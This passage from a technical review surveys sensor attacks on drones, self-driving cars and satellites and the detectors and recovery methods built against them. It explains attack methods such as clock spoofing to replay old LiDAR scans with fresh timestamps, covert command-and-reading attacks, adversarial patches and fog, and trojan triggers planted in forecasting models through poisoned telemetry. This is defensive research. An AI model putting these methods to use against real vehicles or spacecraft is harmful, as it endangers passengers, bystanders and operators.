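Wang and colleagues therefore combine the CUSUM with a running average of the signed residual:

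A(k) = λ r′(k) + (1 − λ) A(k−1).

Here r′ is the residual after clipping it to a fixed range, so that one large spike can't dominate, and λ sets how much weight the newest value gets. A smaller λ filters out more noise but delays the alarm. The detector raises an alarm if either the CUSUM or the size of the running average exceeds its threshold. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) had already used a two-sided CUSUM, which also keeps the residual's sign.

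The evaluation used a flight simulator and a real quadcopter, with 50 flights per test. The new detector caught most gyroscope attacks of 0.04 and 0.06 radians per second, while the plain CUSUM missed more of them. At 0.3 radians per second, every detector tested caught every attack. The strongest simulated sound attacks triggered an alarm within one reading, or 4 milliseconds. The new detector also limited stealthy attacks more than the other detectors did.

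A stealthy gyroscope attack can still delay the alarm by several hundred milliseconds. During that time, false readings could corrupt the estimate that the detector uses for its predictions. VIMU therefore holds gyroscope readings in a short queue before using them to correct the estimate, and discards the queue if the alarm goes off.

The new detector made little difference for satellite position readings, which vibration hardly affects. A constant false offset took up to a second to detect. An attack that falsified position and speed together took 7 to 9 seconds to detect with either SAVIOR's or VIMU's method.

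Wang and colleagues count at most one false alarm per flight, however often the detector goes off. Their rates therefore can't be converted into false alarms per hour or compared directly with the 0.5% per reading in the earlier example.

#### Delays compared

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out that residual-based detectors respond well to sudden offsets but take a long time to raise an alarm when a reading drifts slowly. Chen, Zhou and Xue (2026), in *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection*, address this with GTF-MAD, a detector that looks for trends over time and learns the relations between sensors from data instead of using equations of motion. On a quadrotor platform, it cut the detection delay for drift attacks from 119 steps to 39.

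| Detector | Vehicle | Attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera detector, 2017 | Wheeled robot | Various attacks on sensors and motors | 0.40 s or less on average |
| SAVIOR, 2020 | Drone | False satellite position | 0.2 s |
| SAVIOR, 2020 | Model car | Lane line shifted by 0.5 m | 0.1 s |
| VIMU, 2025 | Drone | Strongest sound attacks on gyroscopes | 0.004 s |
| VIMU, 2025 | Drone | Constant offset in satellite position | 1 s or less |
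| VIMU, 2025 | Drone | False satellite position and speed | 7–9 s |
| GTF-MAD, 2026 | Drone | Slow drift | 39 steps |

The delays depend heavily on the size of the attack, so the table doesn't rank the detectors. A delay of 39 steps would be 3.9 seconds at 10 readings a second but 0.39 seconds at 100. The table suggests that large, sudden changes are easy to catch within the half-second that some attacks last, and that gradual or consistent ones take much longer.

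### Covert attacks and deliberate test movements

An attacker who controls both the commands and the readings can keep an attack from affecting the residual. The attacker alters the commands, calculates how the vehicle will respond to the change, and subtracts that response from the readings. The detector then receives the same readings it would have received without the attack. Control engineers call this a covert attack.

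*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) simulates covert and replay attacks on a simplified drone, with 10 readings a second. The covert attack evaded the detector for ordinary faults but triggered a separate detector for attacks. The replay attack also triggered the attack detector, but it hid a fault that occurred at the same time. The replayed readings came from before the fault, so an operator would know about the attack but not the fault.

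An autonomous system can also make small movements that the attacker doesn't expect. If a drone tilts slightly, genuine readings should change in a predictable way, but a recording or a false signal prepared in advance will not change in that way. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical method for choosing these movements. The method assumes that the noise stays within known limits and that the attacker can't reach some of the sensors.

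One method uses the secure sensors to calculate the set of readings that would be possible without an attack. It then calculates the set that would be possible under attack, for each combination of sensors the attacker might control. A reading that falls where these sets overlap could be genuine or false, so the method plans a few steps ahead and adds small changes to the commands to push the sets apart. Detection is guaranteed once the sets no longer overlap, as long as the assumptions about noise and secure sensors hold.

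Tian and colleagues tested this in a simulation of drone navigation with stealthy attacks on the satellite receiver and the LiDAR. Larger movements separate the sets faster but disturb the flight more, so the researchers also provide a way to choose a limit on the movements before takeoff.

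## Comparing successive frames and separate sensors

Sustaining a false reading is harder than producing one, because it must stay consistent with later frames and other sensors. Suppose an attacker makes a LiDAR detect a nonexistent car 30 metres ahead. On the next sweep, the false car must appear somewhere a real car could have reached. When it appears 20 metres away, it should look 50% wider in the camera image than it did at 30 metres, and the radar should measure a matching closing speed. A detector can check these relations without a model of the vehicle's own controls.

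Comparing frames or sensors is more useful when an attack can fool one without fooling the others. A second camera adds little if the same patch fools both. Extra frames also add little if the patch looks the same in all of them.

### Voting over successive frames

Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, consider a car approaching a traffic sign on which someone may have put adversarial stickers. Their detector, VisionGuard*, works as follows:

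1. Collect the video frames that show the sign.
2. Brighten each frame and run the sign classifier on both the original and the brightened version.
3. Flag the frame if the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold.
4. Classify the sign as attacked if at least half of the last T frames have a flag.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble feature squeezing, with brightness in place of smoothing. The fourth step is what uses time. If each single-frame verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

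10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94.

Kaur and colleagues prove that voting beats a single verdict under three conditions. The verdicts must be independent, each must be right with a probability p above 0.5, and the number of frames L must satisfy

L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)².

For p = 0.8 this requires 13 frames, although five already help, because the proof uses a cautious bound. For p = 0.6 it requires 81. (The paper's own examples, about 40 frames for p = 0.6 and 5 for p = 0.9, are half of what its formula gives.)

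The condition a sticker is most likely to violate is independence between frames. Suppose the detector catches four stickers out of five in every frame and the fifth in none. It is then right about 80% of attacked signs, whether it uses a single frame or a vote over many. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If the detector recognises a particular sticker in only 40% of frames, a vote over five independent frames is right 32% of the time, and adding more frames pushes its accuracy towards zero.

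Both effects appear in the experiments. Kaur and colleagues filmed clean and stickered signs with a phone at 30 frames a second, starting about 15 metres away. They also applied the vote to two other single-frame detectors. One measures how far the classifier's internal values are from those it produces for clean images, and the other filters noise from the image and checks whether the label changes. The table shows the share of frames for which each verdict was right.

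| Detector | Sign | One frame | Last 30 frames | All frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Clean stop | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Brightness | Attacked stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Brightness | Attacked yield | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Internal values | Attacked speed limit | 82.2% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Internal values | Attacked yield | 34.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Noise filter | Attacked speed limit | 34.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

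Voting improved most of the detectors that were already good but made the noise filter much worse on speed limit signs. Before using voting, an operator would need to know which attacks a detector recognises more than half the time. After voting over all the frames so far, even the best detector flagged 7% of the frames showing a clean stop sign, which is far too many for a car that regularly passes stop signs.

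A vote also takes time to change. Stickers are in place from the first frame, so the early frames already count against them. But if an attack begins while the sign is in view, it needs 15 frames, or half a second, to fill half of a 30-frame window. The image that fooled Mobileye's system in 125 milliseconds would occupy about four frames.

### Agreement between overlapping cameras

Sparse attacks are an even bigger problem for voting, because a majority vote would discard the few affected frames as errors. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two self-driving agents in CARLA, an open driving simulator. One attack simulated the blur that sound can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. On a 1.1-kilometre route, the agent Transfuser scored 100 without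 an attack, 0.13 with blur in every frame, and 36 with blur in only every eleventh frame, about twice a second.

The other attacks added ghost objects to the image, or coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and their effects were less regular. The other agent, Interfuser, scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in three of the runs with interference. The test used only one route, so small differences between these scores mean little, though the collapse under constant blur is clear.

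The AD² detector labels each moment separately as clean, blur, ghost objects or interference. It takes the current and previous image from each of three cameras with overlapping views. A small convolutional network turns each image into 64 numbers. One transformer layer then compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. Transformer layers learn how much weight to give each item in relation to the others.

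Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test example correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector based on a larger image network, labelled 98.1% correctly. AD² has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per example, while CyberDet has 23.5 million and takes 0.26 milliseconds.

AD²'s perfect score is weaker evidence for consistency checking than it seems. CyberDet lacks AD²'s comparison layers, so those layers can account for at most the last two percentage points. Each label also depends only on the current image. A clean image that follows an attacked one is labelled clean even though the two disagree, and two blurred images in a row may agree well. To get every case right, the network must recognise what an attack looks like, and it was trained on the same three attacks used in the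 test. When the researchers instead modelled only clean images, blurred images were partly distinguishable from clean ones, but images with ghost objects or interference were mixed in with the clean data. AD² might therefore miss an unfamiliar attack.

The test also has too few clean examples to establish a low enough false alarm rate. With no false alarms among 1,780 clean examples, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns.

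A vehicle can also compare two models that look at the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use an object detector, which draws boxes, and a segmentation model, which outlines each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently. If C_det and C_seg are the shares of each model's detections that have a match, the consistency score is

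C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg).

If six of the detector's ten objects match six of the segmentation model's eight, C is 0.67. On 1,000 road images, C averaged 0.91 for one pair of models. It fell to 0.1 under a PGD attack on the detector and to 0.06 under a PGD attack on the segmentation model.

Across 30 pairs of models, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures. An attack on one model also disrupted the other, but the two then made different mistakes. Even when the attacker tried to make the mistakes match, the area was 0.95. But this check can't detect a false scene that both models interpret in the same way. For example, if someone projects a convincing image of a pedestrian onto the road, both may report a pedestrian.

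### Old data with a new timestamp

Cameras and LiDARs take readings at different moments, so a car has to decide which image belongs with which scan. It usually pairs those with the closest timestamps and accepts a pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where t_C and t_L are the camera and LiDAR timestamps and τ is a tolerance. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attack this step. If a scan from 12.0 seconds carries the timestamp 12.5, the car pairs it with the image from 12.5 seconds. The reported gap is zero and the real one is half a second. Every measurement is genuine, so a detector that looks for altered readings has nothing to find.

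The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network. On a testbed of four small computers, Shahriar and colleagues connected a device that advertised itself as the most accurate clock, and the others adopted its time. The device then repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. The car's software accepted camera–LiDAR pairs whose timestamps were within its 0.1-second tolerance, even though their true capture times were much further apart.

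#### Effects on detection and tracking

The researchers also delayed recorded data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets. They measured object detection by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses objects or reports them in the wrong place.

| Model and data | Delay | Score for cars |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | None | 84.1 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 |
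| BEVFusion, nuScenes | None | 88.8 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | LiDAR, one frame | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | LiDAR and camera, one frame each | 9.6 |

KITTI frames are about a tenth of a second apart. The detector may still detect a car but place it where it was a moment ago. If a box around a four-metre car is off by one metre along its length, it shares only 60% of the combined area with the true box, and a strict scoring rule counts that as a miss. Some of the drop in detection score therefore comes from small position errors rather than undetected cars. At motorway speed the error is no longer small, because the vehicle carrying the sensors gets almost three metres closer to a stationary object between frames.

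Delaying only the camera data barely affected MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's detection score for cars by about 7%. Tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay reduced a standard tracking score by 73%.

When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by the same five frames, the tracking score fell by only 1.4%. With random delays of up to five frames, it fell by 60.5%. A shared delay keeps the two sensors in agreement, so comparing them can't reveal it. The car would still be acting on old information, and at 27 metres per second it would travel 13.5 metres during a half-second delay.

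They then attacked Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator. Their program impersonated the car's three LiDARs and sent old scans with fresh timestamps just before the real scans were due. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed.

#### A detector for misaligned data

Shahriar and colleagues' detector first uses a network to convert camera and LiDAR data into a common form, where data from the same moment should look similar. It compares each of the last three camera frames with each of the last three LiDAR scans, which gives a table of nine similarities. On clean data, the highest values should lie on the diagonal, where the frame and scan come from the same moment. If the LiDAR is one frame late, each scan matches the previous image better, and the high values move off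 the diagonal. A one-class support vector machine then flags unusual tables.

| Attack | Area under the ROC curve, KITTI | Area under the ROC curve, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Random | 0.918 | 0.881 |

For the random attack on nuScenes, the detector would score a clean example as more suspicious than an attacked one about 12% of the time. Shahriar and colleagues explain that random shifts sometimes leave neighbouring frames correctly aligned, which makes the attack hard to tell from ordinary timing jitter. They also doubt that a detector trained on so few timing patterns would work on unfamiliar roads or against an attacker who adapts to it. Their clean training and test examples came from the same datasets, so the results don't show how well it would work on unfamiliar roads. They also didn't test the attack on a real vehicle, where network delays vary and the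 attacker has less control over timing.

In some scenes, comparing a scan with a camera image cannot reveal a delay. When a car waits at a red light and nothing around it moves, an old scan matches a new image. An attack that delays the scans can therefore begin undetected, though it does no harm until something moves.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding wheel-speed and inertial data, which could expose a delay that the camera and LiDAR share. They also recommend sequence numbers, several independent clocks and cryptographic signatures on timestamps. The signatures would stop an outsider from relabelling old scans, though probably not someone who controls the sensor's computer.

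### Which sensor to stop trusting

When two sensors disagree, a third can help identify which one is wrong. Suppose the wheel sensors and LiDAR agree on the car's speed and the satellite receiver doesn't. If each sensor has a 1% chance of being under attack, independently of the others, a false satellite reading is about 100 times as likely as simultaneous attacks on the other two. This calculation no longer holds if the wheel sensors and LiDAR share a network that the attacker controls.

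*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a method that records which sensors contribute to which parts of the vehicle's estimated state, and updates the probability of an attack on each sensor as alarms come in. The method disables only the sensors it classifies as compromised, and probes a sensor when that sensor's status is uncertain.

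The vehicle then needs something to replace the missing readings. *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) introduced "software sensors", which predict what each physical sensor should measure and can replace the physical sensors one at a time. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presented DeLorean, which identifies the attacked sensors and then uses the vehicle's earlier states to fill in for them.

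Predictions are useful only for a short time, because even a small acceleration error soon puts the estimated position off by metres. Predictions from a car's own motion also contain no information about a pedestrian who steps into the road, so they are a much better substitute for a satellite receiver than for a camera.

### Measured recoveries

Accurate replacement readings may not be enough if the controller overreacts. Most drones use a PID controller, which sets the motors according to the difference between the drone's target position and the position its sensors measure. Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *PID-Piper* that false satellite readings causing a position error of at most 0.2 metres made one drone's roll angle swing between −10 and +20 degrees.

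An LSTM trained on missions without attacks predicts the PID controller's normal output. A CUSUM test tracks the difference between this prediction and the controller's actual output. When the test raises an alarm, the LSTM takes over, and the PID controller resumes once the two outputs agree again. The table compares this method with three others, each tested on 30 simulated missions with attacks and 30 without.

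| Method | Completed under attack | Crashed or stalled under attack | Needless recoveries without attack | Missions lost to needless recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Piper | 25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Software sensors | 4 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| SAVIOR, with recovery added | 0 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Choi and colleagues' earlier detector, with recovery added | 0 | 26 | 7 | 7 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers extended the last two detectors themselves and had to rebuild the software sensors without the original code. PID-Piper also succeeded in about 87% of attacked missions on two real drones and a rover, where success meant ending within 10 metres of the destination. That margin may be acceptable for a drone over a field, but it is about three lane widths for a car.

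Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) apply a stricter test of recovery in *SpecGuard*, arguing that a drone must not only avoid crashing but also stay within its permitted area and not fly too low. They use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train a recovery controller to follow 12 rules about obstacles, boundaries, altitude and speed. After an alarm, the system drops the attacked sensor, estimates the vehicle's state from the others and hands over to this controller.

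In simulated missions with large, obvious attacks, *SpecGuard* recovered the vehicle 92% of the time, counting a recovery as successful if the vehicle came within five metres of the final waypoint. Five earlier methods, including PID-Piper and DeLorean, succeeded 37.5% to 46% of the time. PID-Piper did much worse than in its own evaluation, probably because the margin was tighter and the new test environments contained obstacles. More than 90% of PID-Piper's failed recoveries ended in a collision, whereas *SpecGuard* had no collisions. Under stealthy attacks, *SpecGuard* recovered the vehicle 90% of the time.

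State reconstruction and the recovery controller both improve the results. With the reconstructed state but the original controller, the recovery rate was only 46%. Training the recovery controller without state reconstruction raised the share of attacks that led to a broken rule from 13.5% to 68%. When the researchers attacked the satellite receiver and gyroscope together, 24% of attacks led to a broken rule. On real vehicles, *SpecGuard* recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20, using about 15% more processor time. As in the PID-Piper tests, the researchers injected the false readings through software.

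A different approach limits where the vehicle can go. The method in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) kept a real drone out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

A drone under attack also needs a safe place to go, since landing immediately could put it in a crowd or in the attacker's hands. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, point out that existing recovery controllers need safe target areas chosen before the mission, and fail if those areas stop being safe. They propose that a language model choose a landing site from the camera image, for instance an empty roof rather than a crowded one, and that a separate program check that the site is safe and reachable. The proposal is untested and relies on the camera being trustworthy.

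### When the alarm is false

In the attack-free missions, PID-Piper took over three times in about 90 minutes of flight. It completed all three missions, but three cases are too few to show that a needless takeover is harmless. *SpecGuard* provides better evidence, because it deliberately triggered false alarms in 500 simulated flights and the recovery controller broke none of its rules. If recovery can continue the mission safely, false alarms are much less harmful, which would allow a lower detection threshold.

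No comparable test exists here for a car in traffic, and stopping on a motorway carries its own risk. Suppose a car travelling at 27 metres per second brakes hard because of a false alarm. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they need a gap of at least 40 metres to avoid a collision. A driver following one second behind has only 27 metres. If the car instead brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by little more than 2 metres before the driver behind reacts. But the car then needs about 180 metres to stop, compared with 46 at 8 metres per second squared, so gentle braking won't prevent a collision with a nearby obstacle that an attack has hidden.

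The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. In the earlier example, where one time step in 10,000 was under attack, fewer than 1% of alarms were real. Braking hard at every alarm would then make sense only if ignoring a real attack did over 100 times as much harm as a needless emergency stop.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest a graded response, in which the car slows down, leaves more space or hands over some control when its confidence is low. Sahu and colleagues mention a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller but leave both to future work. A car that halts at every disagreement would be easier to attack, because attackers could stop it with crude interference to one sensor instead of having to fake a convincing car.

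## Attacks and checks on satellite observations over time

An analyst who doubts a satellite image can compare it with a later frame and with data from a different sensor, as a car can. The main difference is time, since a car may have half a second, while the next image of a field from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites comes about five days later.

### From repeated images to a seasonal curve

An observation satellite passes over the same places on a regular schedule. Each image records how much sunlight the ground reflects in several spectral bands. The values for one pixel over a year of images form a multivariate time series, with one value per band on each date. *Multimodal Crop Type Classification Fusing Multi-Spectral Satellite Time Series* (2022) uses ten Sentinel-2 bands, with pixels 10 to 20 metres wide.

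Analysts often combine two bands into a vegetation index,

(N − R) / (N + R),

where N is the reflectance in the near infrared and R the reflectance in red. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect most of the near infrared. A wheat field with N = 0.40 and R = 0.04 has an index of 0.82, while bare soil is often around 0.2. The index of a wheat field rises in spring and falls as the crop ripens. A felled forest shows a sudden drop, and a new building replaces the seasonal cycle with a nearly flat line.

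A classifier can learn to recognise these curves. *BreizhCrops* (Rußwurm, Pelletier and colleagues, 2019) provides a standard dataset for this task, with Sentinel-2 time series of fields in Brittany and the crop grown in each. It compares seven neural networks and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on this data.

### Who could gain, and where they could act

*Multi-Modal Temporal Attention Models for Crop Mapping from Satellite Time Series* (2021) lists subsidy allocation and food price prediction among the uses of crop maps. A farmer or a trader could therefore profit from a false crop label. Agencies that pay subsidies may want to find wrong declarations early in the season, according to *Crop Rotation Modeling for Deep Learning-Based Parcel Classification from Satellite Time Series* (2021). Someone who illegally fells trees or puts up a building would want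 the change to go unnoticed. These motives are plausible, but they don't come from documented cases.

An attacker could alter the ground, for instance by covering part of it. The change would appear in every satellite's images, but the attacker can only cover a small area and has to use real materials. Green paint may look like grass in visible light but not reflect near-infrared light as leaves do.

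The atmosphere also affects the image, but nobody can shape a real cloud precisely enough to mislead a particular classifier. Researchers instead add false clouds to the image file. In practice, an attacker would need access to the processing chain to do this, and could then change any pixel on any date. Sentinel-2 images are public, so comparing the altered file with another copy would expose the change, unless the attacker made it before the image was released.

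### One patch on several dates

*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) presented the first attack designed to work on several satellite images of the same place. The researchers digitally placed an opaque coloured square in the middle of each image and adjusted its colours until a classifier gave the chosen label, such as "hospital". The square had to stay the same on every date, even though the season, light and viewing angle changed.

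For m images x₁, …, x_m, they looked for the patch r that minimises

Σ J(x_i ⊕ t_i(r), ℓ) + λ Σ d_i.

The label ℓ is the one the attacker wants, and J is the classifier's loss for that label. The function t_i scales the patch to the resolution of image i, and ⊕ pastes the patch over the scene. The penalty d_i is lower for patches that blend in with the scene and follow its strong edges.

They tested 66 sequences of at least eight images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

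| Patch width | Images used to design it | Attacker's label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Designing the patch on four images instead of one raised its success rate, but the gain may come from the design images themselves. The success rates appear to cover whole sequences, including the images used to design the patch. If a patch always worked on those images and never on any others, its success rate on an eight-image sequence would be 12.5% with one design image and 50% with four. The measured rates are not far from these. An attacker needs the patch to work on future passes, and the published figures don't show how often it would.

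The patches caused many errors on images that weren't used to design them, since one design image can't account for error rates of 38% or more. A plain square over the middle of a scene might also cause errors, but none of the six experiments included one for comparison. Conditions also favoured the attacks, because Czaja and colleagues excluded images with much cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle, and nobody built a patch on the ground.

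The classifier labelled each image separately, so the study didn't test a model that reads a seasonal curve. It does suggest a simple check of whether the labels agree from one date to the next. Just as a LiDAR ghost has to appear in many sweeps, a patch would have to work on every date to pass this check, and one that works on 53% of images will often fail on at least one of eight dates.

### False clouds and fog

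More recent attacks disguise the perturbation as a natural part of a satellite image. In *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) generate clouds from Perlin noise, a standard way to draw natural textures in computer graphics. Their black-box attack starts with 100 random clouds and observes the classifier's output for each. It then repeatedly combines the clouds into new candidates and keeps the better ones until one changes the label.

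Across eight networks, the attack succeeded on 90.7% of images in one dataset and 94.7% in another, with successful attacks averaging 207 and 149 queries. At 100 candidates per round, that is about two rounds, so a nearly random cloud was probably enough for many images. Ordinary clouds may therefore cause some of the same errors, which would make an attack harder to tell from bad weather.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, use the classifier's gradient to design adversarial fog. Their white-box attack succeeded on 96.8% and 99.96% of images in the same two collections. When they designed the fog on three networks and tested it on five others, the attack succeeded on 51.6% and 83.7%. Most networks kept over 90% of their normal accuracy under plain fog of the same density.

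The fog is less natural than it looks. The attack takes 20 gradient steps, which together can change a pixel by at most about 10 of 255 brightness levels after blending, so it is close to a conventional gradient attack with fog on top. The smoothing after each step reaches only about a pixel, which is well under a metre on the ground in the first dataset, and real fog can't be controlled that finely.

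Both attacks target single images, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work against a classifier that uses a whole season of images. Crop-mapping software usually screens out clouds before classifying. If it recognised the false cloud, the series would lose only that date.

### What nobody seems to have tested

No one appears to have published an attack on a classifier of seasonal satellite curves, or a detector for such an attack. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a survey of remote sensing, reports that most attacks on image classifiers in the field come from computer vision and are digital.

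The closest work is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which studies models that compare two images of a place and label what changed. The attacker uses PGD to alter the earlier image, the later one or both. Altering only one tests whether a single false image can corrupt the labels for both dates. These models use only two dates, far fewer than a season of observations contains.

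Natural disturbances have received more attention than attacks. *Tackling fluffy clouds* (2024) tests field-boundary mapping on series of 16 images, with synthetic clouds covering a quarter, half or three quarters of the scene. The clouds are not designed to mislead the model.

The UCR results suggest that crop classifiers are vulnerable too, since both tasks use similar networks on short series. But they don't show how large a change an attacker would need, or whether the change would survive cloud screening and smoothing.

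### A check on twelve dates

Revisits and a second instrument could expose a false reading. Suppose, for example, that an insurance policy pays out if a wheat field's vegetation index falls below 0.5 in May, as it might after hail. Someone with access to the stored image from 31 May raises the field's red reflectance from 0.04 to 0.15, which lowers the index from 0.82 to 0.45.

The table compares the field with the average of nearby wheat fields, which serves as the seasonal curve. The last column shows the same comparison for radar images from that week. All the numbers are invented. The check flags a difference of more than 0.15 in the index or 1 decibel in the radar signal.

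| Date | Nearby fields | This field | Difference | Radar difference (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 | +0.2 |
| 11 April | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 21 April | 0.60 | 0.41 | **−0.19** | +0.3 |
| 1 May | 0.68 | 0.69 | +0.01 | 0.0 |
| 11 May | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.3 |
| 21 May | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 | +0.1 |
| 31 May | 0.81 | 0.45 | **−0.36** | −0.2 |
| 10 June | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 | +0.2 |
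| 20 June | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| 30 June | 0.57 | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| 10 July | 0.40 | 0.22 | **−0.18** | **−2.6** |
| 20 July | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.3 |

The index looks suspicious on three dates, but only one of them was attacked. On 10 July the index was low because the farmer had harvested before the neighbours. The radar signal also changed, and the index stayed low on the next date, so the drop was real.

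On 31 May the radar signal was normal, and the index was back at 0.80 ten days later. Wheat flattened by hail would not recover that quickly, so the 31 May reading must be wrong. But the 21 April reading was wrong too, because the cloud screening had missed a thin cloud. Clouds reflect red and near-infrared light about equally. If a thin cloud with a reflectance of 0.6 supplied a fifth of the signal, it would lower an index of 0.82 to about 0.49, nearly as far as the attack did.

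The two checks can therefore show that a reading is false, but not whether someone falsified it. An insurer might not need to know whether someone did, since it can ignore the reading either way. An analyst who wants to know could look at the other bands and the surrounding fields, because a cloud over one field usually covers its neighbors too.

### Clouds, harvests and the time to check

Clouds would cause many false alarms. *Big Earth Data and Machine Learning for Sustainable and Resilient Agriculture* (2022) describes a year of Sentinel-2 images in which 19 of 39 were clouded. *Multimodal Crop Type Classification Fusing Multi-Spectral Satellite Time Series* notes that noise remains even after cloud screening. Its processing chain removes outliers and then fits a smooth curve, which would probably also remove a single altered date. Smoothing would be much less effective against small changes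 spread over all twelve dates, which could also stay below the 0.15 limit in the example.

Harvests cause false alarms because they are sudden and don't happen everywhere at once. Sowing dates, farming practices and weather also change the curve for the same crop (*A Sentinel-2 multi-year, multi-country benchmark dataset for crop classification and segmentation*, 2022). Radar works through cloud, but moisture and terrain affect its signal, so a local shower could produce a difference unrelated to the crop.

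With 100,000 fields and twelve dates, a false alarm rate of 1% means 12,000 false alarms in a season. An agency could automatically compare the flagged fields with radar data and send an inspector only to those that remain unexplained.

A crop agency loses little by waiting for another image. In the days between images, staff can use their own judgement and gather evidence from outside the data, such as by visiting the field. Waiting is less useful when the decision is urgent, as after a flood, or when clouds hide the next few images.

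### The spacecraft's own readings

Satellites also send telemetry, such as temperature and power readings, which operators use to check the spacecraft's health. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked time-series anomaly detectors by changing readings by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. With PGD, one detector's F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.687 on data from a Mars rover, and from 0.894 to 0.775 on data from NASA's soil-moisture satellite SMAP. With perturbations computed on a simpler model instead, the scores were 0.727 and 0.815.

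They also attacked a detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using for its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. PGD increased the detector's prediction error by a factor of up to 42 and made the detector flag everything as anomalous. The reported F1 score of 0.50 doesn't fit this, because flagging everything when 1% of the data are anomalous gives a score of about 0.02. But the detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline when the paper appeared.

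This attack causes false alarms rather than hiding faults. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) describes a system that monitored over 700 channels and more than a million values a day, and warns that even a couple of false alarms can alienate operators. Many spacecraft still rely on fixed limits for each reading, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). A change of a tenth of a standard deviation would rarely cross such a limit, so fixed limits may resist this attack better, although they miss faults that stay within them.

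An attacker could also tamper with the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) describes a test in which researchers played an intruder who breaks into the ground systems, alters a navigation model and loads it back onto the spacecraft. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct route. Operators regularly retrain their forecasting models on new telemetry, which an attacker could falsify in transit or on a server.

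The falsified data can teach the model a hidden trigger T, a pattern that makes it misbehave. In a competition run with the European Space Agency, the poisoned models repeated the trigger in their forecasts:

f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T,

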